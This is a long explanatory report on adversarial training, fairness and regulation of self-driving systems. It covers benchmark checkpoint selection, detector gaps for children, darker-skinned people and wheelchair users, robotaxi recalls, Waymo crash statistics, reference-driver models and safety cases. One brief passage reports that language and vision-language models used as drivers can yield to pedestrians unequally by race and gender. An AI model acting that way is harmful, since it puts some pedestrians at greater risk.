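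SparseDrive's result is less certain because of how its final version was chosen. The model was trained for five passes through the data, but the paper reports the version from the second pass because closed-loop performance peaked there and then got worse. NeuroNCAP is the paper's only closed-loop test, so it was apparently also used to choose the version. Luck in choosing the best of five versions can't explain a 24.5-point fall in the collision rate. If the 2,000 runs were independent, chance would typically move the rate by only about one point, though the true figure is higher because the runs are variations on just 20 situations. The more serious concern is that the benefit shrank with further training, so a developer who couldn't check the benchmark after every pass wouldn't have known when to stop.

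Retraining also moved SparseDrive further from normal human driving. On the standard nuScenes test, its error three seconds ahead rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and the share of plans that would hit something at that point rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. UniAD's error barely changed, going from 1.77 to 1.73 metres. Some of SparseDrive's extra error may be harmless, since open-loop scores can penalise safe driving. But Theocharous and colleagues tested ordinary driving only in open loop, so nobody knows whether SparseDrive, which now has far fewer collisions in staged scenarios, also brakes or swerves when it shouldn't.

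### Is worst-case training the best use of the budget?

Even if hardening helps, another training method might help more for the same amount of computing. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to spend 300,000 training steps in the MetaDrive simulator, all starting from the same 400 recorded Waymo scenes. One policy trained on the recorded traffic, one on scenes that went from easy to hard, and one against CAT's opponents. The fourth followed a staged strategy that the researchers found through evolutionary search.

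In the search, Ye and colleagues trained ten policies at a time on different mixtures of scenes, kept the ones that drove best, and varied those policies' mixtures for the next round. After 12 rounds, they averaged the most successful mixtures into six stages. The stages start with dense traffic, move through calm driving, fast interactions and difficult road layouts, and end with slow, well-spaced traffic, so the danger doesn't increase steadily.

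The table shows averages over five training runs. The overall score, out of 100, combines successful drives, collisions and leaving the road on two sets of test scenes.

| Training | Overall score | Collisions, Waymo | Collisions, nuScenes | Left the road, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 78.62 ± 1.55 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy to hard | 79.77 ± 1.36 | 15.2% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
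| CAT | 80.09 ± 1.87 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Staged strategy | 82.71 ± 0.42 | 13.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

CAT's advantage over plain recorded traffic is small enough to be chance. The staged strategy's lead over CAT is more convincing because it is larger and the strategy's results hardly varied between runs. But CAT had fewer collisions on the nuScenes scenes, where the staged strategy did better overall mainly because its cars stayed on the road. CAT's opponents are designed only to cause collisions, so it makes sense that training against them doesn't improve lane keeping.

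The equal budget excludes the 3 million steps used to find the strategy. If a company reused the strategy for ten policies, each would take 600,000 steps on average with the search included, twice as many as the alternatives. The search also used 50 other nuScenes scenes to judge its candidates, an advantage that CAT didn't have. 300,000 steps may also be too few for CAT, since CAT-style training in the AlignADV experiments took about 950,000 steps to bring the crash rate below 16%.

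The study gives reason to doubt that a planner should face its worst case in every training drive, but it does not justify dropping adversarial scenes. The staged strategy drew on a pool of 2,568 scenes, including 658 generated by CAT. Its success suggests that adversarial scenes work better as part of a varied set, at least in a short training run.

### The missing road trial

Public road data can't show whether hardening improves driving outside the training scenarios, because it compares self-driving cars with human drivers, not one training method with another. Waymo reports about 171 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars' sensors, maps and software all contributed to that record, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The Mcity track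 test of near-miss training comes closer to isolating that effect, but its reported 90% improvement has no stated baseline.

A useful trial would compare two versions of one company's software with the same network and training budget. Part of that budget would go to adversarial scenes for one version and to more ordinary driving for the other. Each car would run a randomly chosen version each day, so that both versions drove in the same cities, weather and traffic.

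The company would have to define its outcomes before the trial. Crash reports need a lot of cleaning. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS researchers removed about a quarter of the reported crashes, for example because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. Besides crashes, the trial should count needless hard stops, injuries to people inside the car, and collisions from behind.

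The main obstacle is the number of miles. For events that happen independently, each version would need roughly:

miles = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two versions' event rates per mile. The factor of 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury-causing crashes per million miles. If adversarial training cut that by a fifth, to 0.56, each version would have to drive about 500 million miles for the trial to have that chance of detecting the reduction. The combined distance, about one billion miles, is roughly six times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of 2025.

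Measuring needless stops would take far less driving. If a car made one every 1,000 miles, a 20% change in that rate would be detectable after about 350,000 miles per version. The company could also test both versions on a closed track first, against hazards that an outside group had designed and kept secret. That would show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar dangers before the cars meet them on public roads.

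## Which people and hazards do the tests leave out?

A detector's accuracy and a fleet's crash rate are both averages, so either can look good while a small group of people fares badly, as in the example of the 1% pass mark. To check for this, researchers need test data that record more than "pedestrian", such as whether the person is a child or uses a wheelchair. Most driving datasets don't include such details.

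### Children, skin tone and darkness

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled pedestrians in BDD100K, a large collection of American street images, as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. The detectors they tested scored better on the lighter-skinned group, with gaps in average precision of 4% to 10%. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference.

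But the test images contained only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people who appeared large enough to label. Wilson and colleagues warn that one model's score for the darker-skinned group could be off by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm a gap of 0.05, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. Their best evidence that the gap wasn't due to chance was that it appeared across many models and training settings.

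A larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Its first version reported that the detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of lighter-skinned ones. News outlets covered the result, and the OECD's international incident monitor lists it as *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023).

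Almost all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with differences of 31 and 28 percentage points. The average difference across the other six was about 0.2 points. In the revised paper, now called *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Sarro and colleagues put the overall gap at 0.44 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In the revised results for dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss slightly fewer darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned ones.

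The revision leaves open whether skin tone sometimes matters. The larger study tested more detectors but reused the skin-tone labels from Wilson's team, so its sample of people wasn't new, and it included only 789 people with darker skin. Other research, cited in a 2025 study of pedestrians' posture, found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light.

The finding about children held up much better. In the revised paper, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. The most accurate detectors had the largest relative gaps. Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults but 27% of children, so a child was about five times as likely to be missed. For CSP, a much weaker detector on these images, the ratio was only about 1.3.

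The data included 591 children and 19,524 adults. The researchers repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap remained. This addresses the imbalance in numbers but not body size, the main confounder. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and detectors struggle with small objects of every kind. A 1.1-metre child 30 metres away looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult 48 metres away.

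Size may therefore explain much of the gap, but it doesn't make the child any safer, because the car still has to stop within 30 metres. If the problem is that children take up too few pixels, a sharper camera could help more than extra pictures of children.

Darkness made detection worse for everyone, and more so for women. In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed about 20% of both men and women by day, but 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night. The revised version also finds that they miss women more often than men at night.

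The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). In rainy images, though, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians, which the paper describes as a possible easing of bias. The rainy images apparently contained only 20 children, since every miss rate for them is a multiple of 5%, and with so few children even a large gap can be statistically insignificant.

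*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, and looked at posture instead of identity. The eight detectors it tested did worse on people standing with their legs together and on people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually looks to an approaching car. Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. With Cascade R-CNN at a mid-range confidence threshold, the miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for people whose right knee was hidden. The overall miss rate was 8.1%.

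These are all miss rates in single pictures, for research detectors that no company is known to use in a robotaxi. A car's cameras capture a child in many frames, and the car may also have LiDAR, so a 44% miss rate doesn't mean it would fail to detect 44% of children. But a detector that does poorly on people who appear small or sideways may miss the same person in frame after frame.

Even a car that detects all pedestrians equally well might not treat them equally. Human drivers are known to yield to pedestrians unequally by race and gender, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) finds that general-purpose language and vision-language models can do the same when used as drivers.

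### How adversarial training can widen a gap

Hardening a detector could widen these differences. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures that Mądry and colleagues used. Each class had the same number of pictures. The table shows the error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

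| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every picture. After adversarial training, it correctly classified about two thirds of the attacked cars but only a sixth of the attacked cats. The training also added 23.5 errors per 100 clean pictures of cats and 4.3 per 100 of cars. Clean errors roughly tripled for both, so adversarial training may make a network worse on all classes, with more added errors in those it already found hard.

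Xu and colleagues answer this with a mathematical model of two classes, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. For example, suppose a detector gives every object a single score and reports a person if the score is above a threshold. Lamp posts, which all look much alike, score −2 on average with a standard deviation of 1. People vary more, and score +2 on average with a standard deviation of 2. If there are equally many of each, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is −0.34. The detector then misses 12% of people and mistakes 5% of lamp posts for people.

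If an attacker can shift any score by 1 in the harmful direction, the two groups move towards each other, and many lamp posts end up close to the old threshold because their scores are tightly packed. Raising the threshold prevents more false alarms from lamp posts than it adds missed people, so the best threshold under attack is +0.24. On clean images, the hardened detector mistakes only 1% of lamp posts for people but misses 19% of the people. Its average error rises only from 8.5% to 10%, but nearly all of its errors are now missed people.

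Xu and colleagues propose limiting how far the error for any class may exceed the average, both on clean images and under attack. They would give more weight in training to classes that break the limit. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement from a related approach, which balances the classes that images belong to and the classes that the network confuses them with. But *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained networks as unsatisfactory.

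It is uncertain how much of this applies to roads. Xu and colleagues used pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, but not road users. Their result concerns classes with different labels, while children and adults share the label "pedestrian". Adversarial training might also make a detector worse at detecting the less typical members of a class, since they too are harder to recognise, but that is a guess. Nobody appears to have published miss rates for children and adults before and after adversarial training. The experiment would be fairly easy, because hardened detectors already exist and Li, Sarro and colleagues have released their labels.

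### A wheelchair moving backwards

Researchers can't use those labels to run such an experiment for wheelchair users. Li, Sarro and colleagues left out disability because they thought annotators couldn't identify it consistently in pictures from a car. Xu and colleagues' remedy has the same limitation, since a developer can't give more weight to a group that the training data don't identify.

Better data have begun to appear. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of over 17,000 images that separates people in wheelchairs from people with crutches or walking frames, but only in indoor scenes such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) presents a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal of more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrians, and tests seven detectors and three tracking methods on it.

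Even the label "wheelchair" covers many kinds of chair. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out that chairs differ in frame, propulsion and appearance, and that the occupant or a bag can hide the distinguishing parts. They collected 467 images to test whether networks trained on other pictures could identify the type of chair. Some networks did well on clean images but much worse on strongly blurred ones. The work aims to help vehicles accommodate wheelchair users, so it doesn't measure whether a car would avoid them.

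The best-known example comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. By her account, she showed simulated self-driving systems a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and the systems would have driven into the friend at an intersection. The developers said they would add more data about wheelchairs, but when Treviranus tried again, the systems did the same thing with greater confidence. She supposes the systems had learned that wheelchairs usually go the other way.

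Her explanation is plausible. If a predictor relies on which way a wheelchair is facing, and the chair rolls backwards at 1 metre per second, the forecast will be wrong by 6 metres after three seconds. The car might predict that the person will have left its lane when they will be in the middle of it. More recordings of ordinary wheelchair users would strengthen the predictor's reliance on facing direction.

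But this is an anecdote, not a published experiment, and it lacks the system names, number of trials and data needed to repeat the test. It also predates current driving networks. Many predictors use a road user's recent positions, which would reveal the backward movement within a second or so. The story is good evidence that a designer can overlook a way of moving, but we can infer little from it about what today's cars would do.

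### Who plays the opponent

An adversarial search could in principle discover the backwards wheelchair by itself, but it would need an opponent that can move like a wheelchair. In published methods, the opponent is almost always a car. CAT, Adv-BMT, STRIVE, KING and AdvSim all use vehicles as opponents, as do Feng and colleagues' safety tests and the staged hazards in CriticalScenes.

Koren and colleagues' adaptive stress testing is an exception because it controls pedestrians at a crossing, but it was used to find faults, not to train the car. Gigaflow's training traffic includes pedestrians and cyclists, but they aren't trying to cause collisions.

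There are practical reasons to focus the tests on vehicles. Traffic recordings contain many of them, and simple equations, such as the bicycle model, describe how a vehicle can move. These equations don't help to separate plausible pedestrian paths from impossible ones, because a pedestrian can stop suddenly, turn on the spot or step backwards.

Official benchmarks have a similar emphasis. According to *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), the United Nations guidelines compare an automated car with a "competent and careful" driver when another car cuts in, when the car ahead brakes, or when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals what was in front of it. Everyone benefits if the car handles these situations well. The guidelines contain much less about ordinary situations in which people's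 interests conflict.

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 specialists about a car that comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger is due at a meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. An opponent that seeks collisions doesn't help test this situation, because the cyclist isn't doing anything dangerous and the car can pass much too close without touching anyone.

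### Failures on the road

Several problems that robotaxis had in 2025 and 2026 also involved no dangerous driver. Hively reports that Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. A few months earlier, Waymo issued a recall because several of its cars had driven into flooded streets. It also recalled cars for entering closed roads and construction zones. Robotaxis have broken traffic rules about school buses as well.

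In the same month as the Zoox recall, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to an opinion article on the transport site Streetsblog. Teoh and colleagues note that another federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old in a school zone.

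The table considers whether an opponent that tries to cause collisions, like those in the methods above, could have produced each problem in training.

| Problem on the road | Could a collision-seeking opponent produce it? |
|---|---|
| Driving into a flooded street | No. The hazard is the road itself, and no other road user needs to be there. |
| Failing to identify smoke | Not by steering other vehicles. A search that also controls sensor errors, like Koren and colleagues', might find something similar. |
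| Entering a closed road or construction zone | Hardly. The barriers don't move, and the mistake happens before anything is hit. |
| Passing a stopped school bus | Only indirectly, if the opponent could be a child who runs out from behind the bus. |
| Blocking an emergency crew | No. A stationary car can block an ambulance without a collision. |
| Hitting a child near a school | Yes, if the opponent could be a pedestrian. |

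A method that keeps only solvable scenes might discard the school bus case even with a child as the opponent, because no car could stop in time once the child runs out. The car should have stopped earlier for the bus, as the law requires.

An opponent that tries to lower the car's whole reward, as ADV-0's does, could cover more of these problems, but only if someone has included them in the reward. A developer who thinks to deduct points for blocking an ambulance can also write an ordinary test for it. The difficult part is thinking of the problem, and searching over other drivers' paths doesn't help with that.

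The comparison shows only which failures this type of search would be unlikely to find. It doesn't show that adversarial training caused the failures, and the companies may use many other kinds of test.

### Fewer crashes, and for whom

Despite these incidents, the overall record is strong. Teoh and colleagues' study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas. This is the 68% reduction mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Hively gives it as roughly 65% and says it is for last year, but the study covers 2021 to 2024. Crashes that injured someone were 81% less common.

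The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that is based on just two crashes. These figures cover only Waymo. IIHS points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Injuries fell partly because the car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so this is weak evidence about the risk of death. Teoh and colleagues add that being safer than the average human driver doesn't make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

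The study has very little data on people outside cars. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. The confidence interval runs from 97% fewer such crashes to 69% more. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had two or three, and the interval runs from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many.

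Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists hardly affect the overall reduction, because they made up only 3.3% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars had hit both groups twice as often as human drivers do, they would have had about 13 such crashes instead of four, and the overall reduction would have been 64% instead of 68%. Koopman and Widen's worry that pedestrian deaths could rise while total deaths fall is therefore arithmetically realistic, though nothing suggests that this has happened here.

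Waymo's own figures, based on more crashes, suggest the opposite. The company counts five crashes that injured a pedestrian, 92% fewer than the 66 predicted by its benchmark for human drivers, and seven that injured a cyclist, 85% fewer than the predicted 46. Waymo's researchers have estimated human crash rates by adding an allowance for crashes that drivers never report to the police, and Teoh and colleagues consider that method reasonable but dependent on its assumptions. Even if the benchmark were double the true human rate, Waymo's cars would still have had far fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would.

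Such a large reduction also limits how badly any sizeable group of pedestrians can be faring. Five injuries is 7.6% of the benchmark's 66, so any group that normally accounts for a larger share of pedestrian injuries must be better off, even if all five injured people belonged to it. A group that accounts for a fifth, for example, would be expected to have about 13 injuries. But a group that accounts for 2% would be expected to have only one or two. Wheelchair users could be twice as likely to be hit by a Waymo car as by a human driver, and the total would barely change.

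Checking this would require crash reports to record who was hit, but current reports don't always identify even broad categories of road user. Police data, for instance, don't distinguish riders of electric scooters and similar devices, so Teoh and colleagues had to exclude crashes involving them from their comparison by crash type.

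## Can a prescribed test show that a vehicle is safe enough?

Regulators can learn little from crash statistics until a fleet has driven many millions of miles, so they must use weaker evidence to decide whether to allow a car on the road. They can test it in prescribed scenarios, or ask its manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a particular use. They can also monitor the car after its release. Recent rules combine these methods but rely heavily on the manufacturer's own argument and records.

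### What the rules ask for

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted common rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026), in two versions. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, which then decide how much of it to write into national law (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It isn't in force yet. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

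The UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools, and continuous monitoring and reporting after release. The drafts relied more on such processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Britain has since pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements (document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). China's mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

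*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is already in force. Its original text sorts scenarios into nominal ones (ordinary driving), critical ones (such as unexpected events, heavy rain or glare) and failures of the car's parts. The car must handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of that domain and defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account any available data on crashes and careful human driving. An amendment in March 2026 added provisions for automated valet parking.

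The EU text's robustness provisions cover missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse by other road users. Its cyber security clause requires protection from "unauthorised access", but a person can put a sticker on a stop sign without access to the car. A manufacturer therefore has to consider the sticker only if the assessor regards it as foreseeable.

The text requires cars to detect wheelchair users, among others, and forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a car can't avoid endangering someone. But this ban concerns deliberate choices between people, so it doesn't cover a detector that misses children more often than adults, even though that puts children in more danger. Manufacturers send their in-use data to the approval authorities, but the public may not see it.

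Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. A fleet could meet both aims while making one group of pedestrians less safe, so the principles themselves will have to include any protection for small groups.

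The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, so it has no robustness or fairness requirements to compare. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on the first such standard. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency also plans an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step that invites public comment. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed national programme on safety and transparency.

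### Passing set scenarios

A fixed scenario is easy to understand and repeat, but it tests only one point in a large range. Suppose a rule covers cut-ins at gaps of 10 to 40 metres and speed differences of 0 to 10 metres per second. Counting only whole numbers, that makes 341 combinations. If a car crashes in three of them, an inspector who tries ten at random has a 91% chance of missing all three. An adversarial search can use near misses to guide it towards the failures, so it's a good way to check a requirement that covers a range.

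ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, helps organise such a search. It derives scenarios from whatever can disturb a car's perception, its judgement of traffic and its control of its own movement. It also separates crashes that a competent and careful driver could prevent from those they couldn't. A search can then look for the worst case in each category, although people still have to choose the categories.

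A developer can train a car to pass a prescribed test without making it much safer. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen with Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Euro NCAP announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design for them. Engineers could tune a car to brake for the standard pedestrian dummy without making it any better at detecting people whose clothes and appearance differ from the dummy's.

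### Who is the careful and competent driver?

A scenario also needs a pass mark. The UN and British rules both refer to a careful and competent human driver, but that standard has to be translated into seconds and metres. A UN guidance proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves this to manufacturers, who would explain their method, with no approach presumed better than another. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objects that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria.

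Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) have proposed a detailed answer. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, present a computer model of a driver, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to minimise surprise. A crash counts as very surprising here because drivers expect and prefer not to crash. The model works like this:

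1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. It can't detect growth below a certain rate.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that follow the rules of the road, but it drops this assumption once the other vehicle starts breaking them.
3. It checks its current plan against those paths. The worse the plan looks, the more surprise it adds to a running total.
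4. When the total reaches a limit, it considers a restricted number of new plans and picks the one with the least expected surprise. It prefers plans that avoid a crash or make it less severe, keep a safe margin, stay in the lane and maintain speed.
5. It carries out the plan with human limitations, such as needing 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

Step 1 explains some of the delay in human reactions. For a vehicle directly ahead, the growth rate is roughly:

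growth rate ≈ w · v / d²

A vehicle's apparent size grows at about wv/d² radians per second, where w is its width, d is its distance and v is the speed at which the gap is closing. If a vehicle 1.8 metres wide is 60 metres away and the gap closes at 5 metres per second, its apparent size grows by 0.0025 radians per second. A driver who can't detect growth slower than 0.003 radians per second wouldn't notice until about one second later, when the gap had shrunk to about 55 metres.

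Step 3 makes the model react faster to more obvious threats. Suppose the model makes a new plan when surprise reaches a limit of 10 units. A car drifting slowly towards the lane might add 1 unit every tenth of a second, so the model would replan after 1 second. A car swerving across the lane might add 5 units every tenth of a second, so the model would replan after 0.2 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming vehicle cuts across the driver's path, and a vehicle from the right fails to give way at a junction. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two, using earlier studies of braking and a British simulator experiment. They then kept the same settings for the junction and compared the results with data from a Canadian simulator. They report that the model closely reproduced when people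 reacted, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out.

The junction result is the best evidence that the model generalises, because nobody had tuned its settings to those drivers. But the researchers still chose the traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way, separately for each situation. In all three situations, the danger came from another vehicle, and the model assumed that this vehicle wouldn't react to the driver. The tests therefore don't show how well the model represents a careful driver near a child or a cyclist.

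Another problem is that the researchers fitted the model to people's actual reactions, and a typical reaction isn't necessarily as careful and competent as the law requires. Someone has to decide which drivers should set the standard.

At present that someone is largely Waymo. Four of the paper's seven authors work there, and Waymo (2026) uses the model to assess its own cars. Small choices about the reference driver can decide the result. A robotaxi that reacts in 0.9 seconds is faster than a reference driver who takes 1 second but slower than one who takes 0.7. At 20 metres per second, the slower reference driver travels 6 metres further before braking, so more crashes would count as unavoidable.

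Nothing suggests that Waymo made the model lenient, and outsiders can check because Waymo has published it. Academics can use the research code under a non-commercial licence to test how different settings affect the results. Waymo is also working with regulators and the standards body SAE to agree on how to use such models. If one becomes an official benchmark, an independent body should choose its settings and fix them before seeing any company's results.

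The benchmark can also mislead if it covers only the response to danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which judged Waymo's system against an earlier driver model in reconstructed fatal collisions, distinguishes this response from the ability to stay out of danger. Suppose human drivers get into 10 dangerous situations per million miles and crash in 20% of them, while a robotaxi gets into 30 and crashes in 10%. The robotaxi is half as likely to crash once in danger, but it has three crashes per million miles and the humans have two. Waymo says the Reference Driver can also model how people anticipate danger, which would help fill this gap.

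For adversarial training, the Reference Driver could be a better test of whether a danger is avoidable than the expert in AlignADV, because the expert knows every other vehicle's future positions, while the Reference Driver has to infer them, as a person would. But a robotaxi has sensors on all sides and can react faster than a person, so a developer who discarded every scene in which the Reference Driver crashed would also discard some crashes that the robotaxi could have avoided.

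### Arguing that a car is safe

A safety case can cover much more than a list of tests can. In one, a developer might claim that a car avoids pedestrians at night, divide this into claims about detection, prediction and braking, and give evidence for each. Adversarial testing is useful because testers try to prove such claims wrong. If a well-funded search finds no pedestrian path that the car fails to avoid, that is better evidence than passing a thousand easy tests.

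The value of a test depends heavily on how well it searches for successful attacks. A developer could truthfully report that a network resisted every attack in the test without mentioning that all the attacks were weak. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against single-step attacks would have passed a single-step test, though multi-step attacks defeated them completely. An assessor therefore needs to know the threat model, how much computing time the attack used, and whether the attacker designed it for that network.

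The list of situations can also be too short. Suppose tests show that a car crashes once per 10 million kilometres in the situations its safety case covers. But a situation outside the list comes up every 10,000 kilometres, and the car crashes in 1% of those cases. That adds one crash per million kilometres, ten times the rate found in the tests.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is meant to prevent such gaps by listing many things to consider. Koopman and Widen explain that it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injuries, and strongly recommends adding up the risks instead of judging each hazard separately. But it defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk according to the safety case, so whoever writes the case also has considerable freedom to decide what it must prove.

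ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers the AI components of road vehicles. Developers who follow it manage their training data, examine how a network's outputs could cause harm, and argue that the network is safe enough for its role. That argument is a natural place to report the results of adversarial training, including any loss of performance on unaltered inputs.

Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless an independent party evaluates them. The risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. UN Regulation 185 provides for confirmatory testing, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's evidence. How independent those checks will be depends partly on who picks the test scenes.

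### Watching what happens after release

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody put in a test. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. CAT's practice drives end at the first collision, so a car trained that way would never practise what to do after one.

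After an incident like this, engineers can rebuild it in a simulator and use an adversarial search to vary where the person lies, how much the sensors can detect and how long the car waits before moving. Testing these variations guards against a repair that works only for the original case. But it can't help the person who was already hurt, which is the main objection to treating monitoring as proof of safety.

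A company can also comply with reporting rules in ways that reveal little. Consumer Reports wants companies to disclose mileage because, without it, readers can't distinguish ten crashes in a million miles from ten in 20 million. The wording of the rules matters too. The EU's list of events that a car must record includes being "involved in a detected collision". If an attack or an ordinary fault hides the obstacle, the driving software may not detect the collision, although the list also includes a signal from the car's separate crash recorder.

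Regulators would like indicators that warn of danger before anyone gets hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study that tested indicators such as following distance on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time.

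Even so, most alarms would be false. If one moment in 100,000 leads to a crash, and an indicator flags 80% of those moments and 15% of all others, only about one alarm in 19,000 would come before a crash. The indicator is more useful for comparing a fleet before and after a software update, because a rise in alarms could mean the new version drives less safely.

Updates are a problem for every kind of safety proof. Hardening a network can change its plans in ordinary traffic, as happened with SparseDrive, so months of good monitoring data from the old version are weak evidence that the new one is safe. The Netherlands has proposed an audited management system for AI so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. Companies could then fix faults faster, but more would depend on their own tests.

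### Open tests and secret tests

If a regulator publishes its test scenes, anyone can check whether they include a wheelchair user or a flooded street, but developers can train on them. Keeping the scenes secret stops developers from preparing for particular ones, but then the public can't tell what the car has passed, and a company that fails might suspect that the test was unfair.

American law makes secrecy especially difficult. Federal vehicle standards have to be objective. In a 1972 case about crash-test dummies, a US appeals court ruled that a compliance test must give identical results under identical conditions. Manufacturers also have to certify a car before they sell it, so they need to know what the test will demand.

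One solution is to publish the rules for generating scenes but not the scenes themselves. The regulator would disclose the types of road user, the ranges of speed and distance, the scoring method and the pass mark. Shortly before each test, a computer would draw new scenes at random within those limits. The regulator could publish them afterwards and never use them again.

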